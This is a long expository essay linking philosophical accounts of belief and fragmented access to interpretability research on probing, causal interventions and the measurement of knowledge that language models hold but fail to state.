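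Dispositionalists identify believing something with a pattern of dispositions to act and react, whatever produces them. The Encyclopedia gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. Nadia would agree that "mariposa" means butterfly, be surprised to see it translated as "spider", and rely on its meaning when reading a story, but she would not use the word in conversation. A dispositionalist can say that she has most of the pattern, and that there may be no more to say about whether she has the belief.

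Traditional dispositionalists also had trouble accounting for beliefs that people are kept from reporting. A man in Moscow in 1937 might have believed that Stalin's purges were wrong but kept quiet out of fear. Many dispositionalists now count private thoughts and feelings as well as public behaviour, so they can say that he expressed the belief to himself.

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that people have the beliefs an observer would attribute to them to make sense of what they do. For example, if a woman boards up her windows and stocks up on food, the belief that a hurricane may be coming explains both. Attributing the belief about "mariposa" to Nadia helps predict how she reads but not how she speaks. Dennett and Davidson accept that two conflicting interpretations can sometimes be equally good, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct.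 Their approach also makes reports less important. Dennett acknowledges that, on his view, a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would have beliefs about what its opponent will do, and such a computer might have no way of stating them.

### Available for some purposes

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, start from a case very like Nadia's. When someone mentions Beatrice Ogden, Jack can immediately say that she lives in apartment 23-H, but he can't name the person who lives in 23-H. If he simply believed that she lived there, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he didn't, he should fail both. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of someone's mind must specify which information is available in which circumstances. They set this out in what they call an access table. Nadia's might look like this:

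| Situation | Information available to Nadia |
|---|---|
| She reads "mariposa" | It means butterfly |
| She has to pick the Spanish for "butterfly" from four words | It is "mariposa" |
| She has to produce the Spanish for "butterfly" | Nothing useful |

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a single mind by a family of probability assignments, each for a different kind of choice. In each situation, the rational action is the one with the highest expected value according to the probabilities that apply there. Suppose a quiz pays Nadia ten euros for a right answer, costs her five for a wrong one, and lets her pass for free. When she reads "mariposa", she is 95 percent sure that it means butterfly, so answering is worth

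0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25 euros.

When she has to produce the word, no guess she can think of seems more than 5 percent likely to be right. Her best guess is then worth at most

0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 5 = −4.25 euros,

so she should pass. If she assigned one fixed probability to "mariposa" being the Spanish for "butterfly", and could use it in both situations, it would recommend the same choice in each.

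This can happen even when someone's memory is working well. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in the letters "mt". Many people have to think before they come up with "dreamt", though they already knew the word and how to spell it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a chess player who makes a move without realising that it allows an easy checkmate, and says the player's problem is "one of access, not ignorance". Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than treating the player as if he had considered an impossible situation in which the move was safe, though he still calls fragmentation a crude simplification.

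An access table doesn't explain *why* information is unavailable. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from an approach that explains limited access by how people process their representations. Elga and Rayo leave the mechanism open so that the same table can describe minds that work very differently. Following Rohit Parikh, they compare this to buying a book, where a customer who wants it quickly may not care whether it was already in a warehouse or printed after the order. But a table with a separate row for every tiny difference in circumstances would only list what someone does, so Elga and Rayo want rows broad enough to reveal patterns in that behavior.

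The table alone does not determine what someone believes. Elga and Rayo deny that people believe whatever is available to them in at least one row, because D.F. would then believe that the block had the width that guided her grip. The view would also give contradictory beliefs to a witness they describe, who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless man. They suggest that someone has a belief if their table predicts enough of the actions and reactions that people ordinarily associate with it. By this standard, Nadia probably believes that "mariposa" is the word for butterfly, but the witness has no clear belief about the beard. Calling the witness "confused" leaves out important information, because the word would apply equally to a witness who picked out beardless men and described a bearded one.

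### From "inaccessible" to "not a belief"

Stich relies partly on an intuition about the ordinary concept of belief when he concludes that inaccessible states are not beliefs. Such intuitions are good evidence of how people use the word "belief", but they don't show that Harman would be wrong about the mind if he used it more broadly. Stich's better argument is that distinguishing beliefs from inaccessible states helps explain what people do. Whichever states they call beliefs, psychologists can expect an inferentially integrated state to combine with new information about almost anything, and an isolated state to have effects only in a narrow area, such as judgements of depth.

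It is also risky to defend the ordinary concept of belief by its explanatory value, because psychology might turn out not to need the concept. Stich himself argued in a 1983 book that there are no beliefs, though he later moderated this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The argument from explanatory value also supports requiring inferential integration much more than it supports requiring report. Block's point about chimpanzees applies here too, since an animal that can't speak might still use a piece of information in many different plans, as people use their beliefs. Conversely, a young child may say "Daddy is a doctor" with little idea of what a doctor is. Robert Stalnaker thought that, at some point as the child learns more, it is best to say she "half" believes it. She can already say the sentence, so the missing part is an understanding of what follows from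 it. Being unable to report something may therefore matter mainly because it often goes with being unable to reason with it. Stich suspected that a common mechanism explained the link, but he didn't know what it was.

On a gradual view, no sharp line separates beliefs from other states, and parts of Stich's paper suggest this view. His intuition is weaker about Hess's photographs than about grammar or depth, and inferential isolation comes in degrees. He also suggests that a state represents a fact by resembling the belief in that fact, for example in its causes or in the inferences it supports, and he sets no minimum for the resemblance. Some states could then fall between the measurement of binocular disparity and an ordinary belief.

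Nadia could pass through several such stages as she forgets more Spanish. She might come to recognise "mariposa" only in a sentence about flowers, and later not at all. Eventually, the only trace left might be that she relearns it faster than a word she has never seen. Psychologists call this kind of effect implicit memory when people do not consciously remember what they learned before. By then, few people would say that she still believed "mariposa" meant butterfly, but they might not be able to say when she had stopped. A gradualist would describe what she could do with the information at each stage, without assuming that the belief disappeared at an exact moment.

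Whether an inaccessible state counts as a belief can depend on what we are trying to explain. If Nadia leaves "mariposa" blank on a vocabulary test, her teacher can reasonably say that she didn't know the word. If she later reads a note containing the word and pretends not to understand it, the teacher can just as reasonably say that she knew what it meant.

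## If a probe can read something from a network, does the network use it?

Nadia's teacher infers what she knows from what she does, whereas a researcher who probes a network starts with information inside it and tries to find out whether the network uses that information. A successful probe doesn't settle this, because the property may be a by-product that the network doesn't use, or the probe may have computed the property when the network never did.

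### Probes that do the work themselves

Suppose a network reads whole numbers, and its activations preserve every digit. A researcher trains a probe to tell from the activations whether each number is prime. A large enough probe, with enough examples, could learn to test for primes itself, and would then succeed even if the network had only copied the digits.

Pimentel and colleagues use similar reasoning in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* to reach the result about sentences and activations mentioned earlier. Let S be a sentence, T some property of it, such as the part of speech of its third word, and R the activations the network computes from it. Processing cannot add information about the input, so I(T, R) ≤ I(T, S). If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, someone could in principle work backwards from the activations to the sentence. That is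 also processing, so I(T, S) ≤ I(T, R), and the two amounts must be equal. The same reasoning applies to an untrained network with random weights, as long as it keeps different sentences distinct.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" concludes that anyone who wants to measure information should use the most accurate probe available, but that a perfect probe would measure a property of the language, not of the network. The paper compares BERT, a transformer that learned to fill in missing words, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Its probes for parts of speech recovered more information from BERT in only five of eleven languages, and slightly less in the other six. Perfect probes would have recovered at least as much from BERT in every language, because BERT's activations identify the word as well as its context. The actual probes evidently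 couldn't learn to extract all the information from the examples they had, so their scores partly measured how easy it was to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this dependence into the definition of information. An encrypted message, like the number 8,051, can hold information that an observer can't extract, so the definition starts with a class V of decoders that the observer is able to use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any decoder in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. The usable information is

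I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information.

A stairwell light shows why the choice of probe class matters. The light has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when exactly one switch is up. Let the state be two numbers, 1 for up and 0 for down, with all four combinations equally likely. The switches determine whether the light is on, so the state carries one bit of information about it. But a linear probe adds up weighted inputs. If it gives a low probability of "on" when both switches are down and a high one when either is up alone, it gives an even higher one when both are up, although the light is then off. On average, it can do no better than always answering one half, which leaves one bit of surprise. A probe that can also multiply the two numbers can predict whether the light is on.

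| State | Mutual information | Usable by a linear probe | Usable by a probe that can multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two switches | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The two switches, plus a number that is 1 when they differ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The extra number in the bottom row adds no mutual information, but it lets a linear probe use the whole bit. Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information. On their definition, it makes sense to say that a network has worked out an answer that was already implicit in its input.

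The ideal decoders for studying a network would be those its own later layers can implement. Linear probes roughly approximate these, since each part of a transformer begins by taking weighted sums of the activation. Many researchers also accept what *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis, that networks hold concepts in linear subspaces. But later layers can do more than take weighted sums, so a linear probe may miss information they use. It may also find information that no later layer uses. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several sciences, similarly argues that information in a brain may not count as a representation, even in a convenient format, if no connection carries it to the rest of the system.

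### Control tasks

In 2019, researchers already worried that large probes were learning tasks instead of revealing what a network had learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggested giving each probe a second task that it could only memorise. Their main task was to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, a language network that predates BERT. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in every sentence. "Cat" might always be 17, for example. Nothing about English predicts this label, so a probe has to recognise the word and remember its number. They then defined

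selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes seem equally good at identifying parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is almost as good at predicting meaningless labels. Much of its success could come from memorising which words are usually nouns. Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer made it easier to tell which word was which.

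Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so it is odd to prefer probes that are bad at it. The control task also removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same random label in the control task. These are good objections if the aim is to measure how much information is present. They have less force if the aim, like Hewitt and Liang's, is to find out how much of the probe's success is due to the network. The worry about memorisation has continued since ELMo, and *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe may seem to find grammatical categories when it is picking up the identity of particular words.

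Researchers now adapt control tasks to whatever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the study's main layers did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so position alone could not explain their performance.

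According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, high selectivity shows that a representation encodes a property. But the network may still not use that property, just as the earlier system of three values did not use its comma count.

### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that don't help with their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer. When they probed one of these networks for tense, using new sentences in both tenses, the probe was right 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probe's accuracy was 82.9 percent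 on a similar network trained on a mixture of tenses.

Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers began with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63 percent, but it was again nearly the same with or without a mixture of tenses.

The researchers did not alter the networks' states, so the tense experiment can't rule out that the networks used tense indirectly. In a simpler experiment, where indirect use is less likely, they trained a network to judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random after the first letter in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller internal states were less likely to encode it. A network with spare capacity may keep much of its input without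 using it, and today's language models have far more capacity than these networks had.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether BERT uses a property by deleting it from the model's activations and measuring how the predictions changed. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed the directions it relied on. Then they trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

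Any large change to activations is likely to do some damage, so for comparison they also removed the same number of random directions. These are some of their results for words that BERT could see in the text:

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Words right before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 94% | 62% | 90% |
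| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 94% | 7% | 12% |

Removing part-of-speech information clearly also removed something BERT's predictions depended on. A probe could also detect the start of a phrase well, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's accuracy, which rose by 0.2 points. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage as removing the directions that carried the property. Most of the damage may therefore have come from the number of directions removed. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT's performance fell, though six is a small number for finding a correlation.

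Elazar and colleagues altered the activations just before BERT's final prediction, so they suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. The effect also depended on the task. When BERT had to fill in a hidden word, removing information about where phrases start lowered its accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2 percent. Both drops were small, but larger than those from removing random directions.

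The result can also depend on how a property is removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing a property from BERT with the original method did less damage than removing random directions, which by that method's standard is no evidence that BERT uses the property. This did not happen with two more precise methods. The original method could therefore have led someone to conclude that BERT did not use properties it was using.

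More recent experiments have found the same gap in other transformers. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* studied small networks that process nested brackets. After "([]{", the most recent bracket still open is "{", so the next closing bracket has to be "}". Probes could recover this bracket, the depth of nesting and a measure of distance within the nested structure. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but performance collapsed when the network was stopped from attending to the most recent open bracket. These interventions are not quite comparable, since one blocked attention and the others deleted directions. But the result makes sense, because which bracket to close depends on the most recent one still open, not on how many are open.

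A probe can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the positions containing the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there. Those positions may have carried intermediate signals from which the network later computed the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the same positions, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

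### Decoding the brain

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers on brain scans. In *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) could tell an object's category from patterns of activity in both the retinotopic cortex, which is laid out like a map of the visual field, and the lateral occipital complex, a later visual area involved in recognising objects. The pattern was stronger on trials that people answered correctly than on trials they got wrong, but only in the lateral occipital complex.

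This suggests that people's answers depended on the pattern in the later area. But the evidence is a correlation, and something else, such as closer attention, could have both strengthened the pattern and improved the answers. People must also have used some of what the retinotopic cortex carried, because most visual signals pass through it, but they may not have used the pattern that the classifier relied on there.

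Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein have argued more generally that we shouldn't infer that part of a brain represents something just because a classifier can decode it from there. The classifier learns from the whole pattern in a scan, with correct labels, and the rest of the brain may have no comparable way to read that pattern.

### A network that plays Othello

Nanda and colleagues' work on Othello-GPT, described earlier, followed a successful probe with a successful intervention. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and a disc flips any enemy discs it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) explains that there are far too many possible games for a network to memorise. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), players in the training games chose legal moves at random, so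 the network had to learn which moves were legal but not which were good. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, and that depends on the whole board.

The network's moves changed to fit the altered board. This is stronger evidence that the network uses what the probe reads than a drop in accuracy after removing something from the network. Damage could make the predictions worse in many ways, but it would be unlikely to produce the right moves for a board that never occurred in that game.

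The choice of labels also matters, for the same reason as in the stairwell. An occupied square holds a black disc if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's. Suppose the network stored only whether the square was "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it was, with every combination equally common. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" would then be perfect, but one for black and white would find no usable information. A researcher who looked only for colours might wrongly conclude that the network wasn't keeping track of the board.

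*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) treats such networks as evidence that language models can learn the rules of a complex system instead of just memorising patterns. It says a world model should ideally preserve the structure of the world it maps. The intervention on single squares supports the narrower claim that which moves the network chooses depends on what it has stored about those squares.

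Even this narrower claim seems enough to meet Harding's conditions for representation. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property for a system performing a task if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the pattern could be wrong. Probes provide evidence that the pattern carries the information, provided the probe isn't computing the property itself, and interventions provide evidence that the system uses it. The altered Othello network shows how a pattern could be wrong. Its internal state had a disc belonging to the wrong player, and its moves were mistaken in the way we would expect from that error.

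Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time. At the same stage of processing, BERT might therefore represent phrase boundaries when it fills in a hidden word but not when it predicts a word it can see. Yetman thinks a general account of representation should not make it relative to a task. But the relativity is useful for interpreting experiments, because an intervention that has no effect on one task may still affect another.

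### When interventions mislead

An intervention can miss information that a network stores twice. It can also appear to succeed by putting the network into a state that it would never reach by itself.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention can move a network's activations outside their natural range. Suppose that a network's natural states for some class of inputs are pairs of numbers on or inside a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the edge of the circle. If an experimenter combines the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its center. The paper also reports that three common intervention methods moved the activations of real networks away from their natural range.

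Unnatural changes to a network's internal values are often harmless, because later layers may ignore the unnatural part. But suppose a network chooses between "he" and "she" using a number g. It also has an idle unit that favours "she" whenever another number, k, exceeds 10, which never happens with ordinary text. An experimenter who raises k to 12 will get "she" and may wrongly conclude that the network normally stores gender in k, when the intervention has activated a pathway that ordinary text never activates. Makelov and colleagues constructed an example of this in 2023, and other researchers disputed how often it happens in practice.

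Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so the models answered as before. Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions, and after each one they could switch off the added pathways to see whether the result had depended on them.

The most worrying results came from distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions to swap between two inputs to produce the answer a hypothesis predicts. It can learn any directions that produce that answer, including ones that use idle pathways. When Liu and Chen used it to change "he" to "she" or the reverse, the added pathways supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100 percent of its successes, at least for pathways that drove individual units outside their normal range. Powerful probes have a similar problem.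 Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible search of this kind could match any network to any algorithm.

Checking whether an altered activation looked natural did not help. On the pronoun task, interventions that worked through an added pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than other successful ones. Liu and Chen had more success when they reran the intervention while keeping each later unit in the network within the range it had in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the effect disappeared, it had depended on unusual activity. This test worked well when individual units left their normal range, but it was unreliable when each unit looked normal and only the combination was unusual.

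They then applied the test to models without added pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, they made the search avoid the directions that carried the real signal, so that any success would be suspicious. About 30 percent of the successful interventions that switched a verb between singular and plural depended on units outside their normal range. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia don't rule out idle pathways whose units stay within their normal range.

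## Do language models hold answers that they fail to give?

A language model may answer a factual question wrongly and then get it right when someone asks again, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the information. To find out how much more a model holds than it says, researchers often supply the right answer and test whether the model's states or outputs distinguish it from wrong ones. Psychologists call this recognition, and people can often recognise something they can't recall.

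### Scoring right answers against wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a way to measure what a model knows without relying on any single answer. They collect many possible answers to a question and give each one a score. The model's knowledge of the question, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score:

K = (pairs where the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

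K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and it would average about one half if the scores carried no information. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the study used only one.

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it would generate the answer. An internal score can use the model's activations, usually through a probe. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

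Suppose the author of an obscure novel is Ana Ruiz, and a model's candidate answers get these invented scores:

| Answer | Right? | Output probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Brandt | no | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Ana Ruiz | yes | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Lena Fischer | no | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| A. Ruiz | yes | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Tom Hale | no | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. Output probability ranks "Ana Ruiz" above Fischer and Hale, and "A. Ruiz" above only Hale, so K is 3/6, or 0.50. The probe ranks "Ana Ruiz" above all three wrong answers and "A. Ruiz" above two, so K is 5/6, or about 0.83. The internal score is 0.33, or 67 percent, higher than the external one.

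Only the order of the scores matters. The probe gives "A. Ruiz" a 32 percent chance of being right, so anyone who used it to judge that answer alone would reject it. Gekhman and colleagues found something similar when they asked Google's Gemma 2 which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Ranking the candidates by output probability got three of eight pairs right. The probe got all eight right, although its top answer, "Volvo Buses", scored only 0.465.

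### Right answers that never come out

The main study used three open models with seven to nine billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from each model and had another language model mark them. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it. They compared a linear probe with three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked.

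K was higher with the probe for every model and every type of question. On average it was 40 percent higher than with the best external score, but the gap was 57 percent for Gemma, 48 percent for Mistral and only 14 percent for Llama. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, it was 12.5 percent. Llama's gap was fairly small largely because asking it whether an answer was correct worked well, much better than using its probability of generating the answer.

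For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The probe reads activations that the model computes after it is given the right answer along with the question. Those activations don't exist while the model is generating an answer, so the result doesn't show that the model had the answer ready and failed to give it. Reading the right answer may bring up an association that the question alone doesn't, as seeing "mariposa" does for Nadia.

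The probe was also only slightly useful for choosing answers. When the models took the most likely token at each step, they answered 21.2 percent of questions correctly. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 percent, and adding right answers by hand where the samples lacked them raised it to 32.0 percent. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one point from choosing among its own samples. K can be high because the probe ranks many pairs correctly, even if it ranks a wrong answer first.

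### Where errors show up inside

In an earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found signs of such knowledge by training probes to tell from a model's activations whether its answer was right. The signal was stronger at the words that answer the question, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", than at the end of the question or answer, where most previous studies had read the activations.

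The measure here is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUC of 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the exact answer. The best method that used only output probabilities reached 0.75. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) also looks for such signals in the key words of the question.

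AUC resembles K, but it usually compares answers to different questions. A detector can therefore do well by recognising which questions are hard, without any information about the right answers. Orgad and colleagues came closer to testing for those answers when they sampled 30 responses to each question and let the probe choose one. For example, Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Blaenavon" once, and the probe correctly chose that answer. These are some of the results for trivia questions:

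| Pattern in the 30 responses | Likeliest token at each step | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Usually right | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Usually the same wrong answer, but sometimes right | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| One right and one wrong answer, about equally often | 32% | 50% | 78% |

The probe helped most when the model often gave a wrong answer but sometimes produced the right one. The third row contains only questions where the model's most frequent answer is wrong, so choosing that answer always fails there. When the model was usually right, choosing its most frequent answer worked better than the probe. The benefit also depended on the model. With the version of Mistral without instruction training, the probe's choices were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the most frequent answer.

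Orgad and colleagues then tested whether a probe trained on one of their ten datasets could find errors in the others. The probes usually did better than chance, but they rarely beat a method that used only output probabilities. When they did, the two tasks were mostly similar, such as two sets of factual questions. A detector trained on trivia may therefore miss mistakes in sentiment analysis. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several separate signals of correctness, so finding one of them doesn't show that a model has a general representation of truth.

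### Did the probe supply the knowledge?

A probe trained on right and wrong answers could learn facts from those answers and then seem to find them in the model. Gekhman and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping every person, product or other entity in the test questions out of the training questions. They also trained classifiers on the same answers using only word frequencies or the vectors the model assigns to tokens before its first layer. On new questions with one right and one wrong answer each, these classifiers were right 49 to 51 percent of the time, which is about chance, while a probe on the model's later activations was right 64 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the probe's training examples did not supply the facts.

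They also tried to stop the probe from learning only which questions the model could answer. They trained it on questions the model usually answered correctly, each paired with a right and a wrong answer that the model had generated. The probe therefore had to distinguish between two answers to the same question. They did not test how much this choice of training data mattered.

Even so, the information a probe finds in a model may not be specific to that model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, using either that model's own activations or another model's. When a model's own activations gave an advantage, they were also better at predicting other models' mistakes, which suggests that they were more informative in general. When the models disagreed about the answer, each model's own activations had an advantage of about 5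 percent on factual questions and none on mathematics. Much of the success of error detectors may therefore come from features of the question that any capable model would pick up.

A separate program that reads only the text can also do about as well as a probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted whether a model's eventual answer would be right from the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer. A probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.758, and a language model fine-tuned to read the same text had an AUC of 0.770, a difference too small to favour either. If a text-reading model like this matched the probe in "Inside-Out", that would show that the probe's success required nothing unique to the model being studied. It would not show that the probe had supplied the answers, because the text-reading model has learned facts from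 its own training.

The information may also reach the output but be used badly by the model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked a small model whether conclusions followed from their premises. The model always answered yes. But its score for "yes" generally exceeded its score for "no" by more when the conclusion was valid, and raising the threshold for "yes" increased its accuracy to 81 percent. G.Y. had the opposite problem, because his cautious criterion led him to say no too often.

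Moving a threshold cannot close the gaps in "Inside-Out", because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged. But the model might favour famous names or short answers, which would change the order, and a better external score could correct for that. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every external score, but the study tested only three. Asking Llama whether an answer was correct closed much of its gap, so a better question might do the same for other models. The amount of hidden knowledge a study finds therefore depends partly on how well researchers elicit answers.

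None of these controls shows that the models use what the probe finds, since Gekhman and colleagues did not alter the activations.

### A first letter on the tip of the tongue

People who can't quite recall a word often find it when someone gives them its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried something similar on 16 open models, without using a probe. They began each response with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Their main results used only answers with at least two tokens, so the first token was never the whole answer.

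This single token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share corrected was similar, between 40 and 50 percent, in all but the three least accurate models. Starting the response with a random token made every model less accurate.

The first token also gives the model a clue. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore had the models reason in writing 16 times without the clue, to see whether they could reach the same answers. Llama-3.1 8B produced the right answer at least once for 77 percent of the errors that the first token had corrected, compared with 59 percent of all its errors. Some of those answers could still be lucky guesses.

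They also compared right clues with wrong ones. For a question about an Olympic city, the wrong clue might be "L" for London. They matched the two clues by how likely the model had been to start its answer with them, and used each clue as the right one for one question and the wrong one for another. They included only questions where the right clue was not among the model's own likely starts. Either clue usually changed the model's answer, but the models continued more confidently after the right one in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

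The models therefore seem to have some information about the right answer beyond what the clue gives them, though the effect is modest. They also had trouble finding the right start without help. When Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, it usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one.

### Facts that only some questions reach

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed in 2023 that a model can store a fact without being able to answer questions about it. They trained models on biographies of invented people, taught them to answer questions about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. When training included only one biography of each person, the models could reproduce the biographies but rarely answered the test questions correctly. When it included several versions with different wording and order, they usually answered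 correctly. With only one version, a model can learn to produce someone's university after the sentences that precede it in the biography, without linking it to the person's name.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap in commercial models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage immediately preceding it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model answered four separate questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without written reasoning.

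The definitions explain some of this gap, because a model had to pass only one of two tests of storage but all four tests of knowledge. If a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each test, and the results were independent, it would seem to have stored 1 − 0.1² = 99 percent of facts but to know only 0.9⁴ = 66 percent. Results for questions about the same fact are not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. The definitions also don't explain why recall was much worse for some facts than for others. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of facts from the most visited pages and could recall 84.6 percent of those. It had stored 94.5 percent of facts from the least visited pages but could recall only 63.3 percent of those. Popular facts probably occur in more wordings, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

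Whether a model can give an answer also depends on the direction of the question. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. They called this the "reversal curse." For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first concert but not which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested still did worse in reverse, though the difference could be modest. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of stored facts in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse. When it reasoned in writing first, the gap shrank from about nine points to two.

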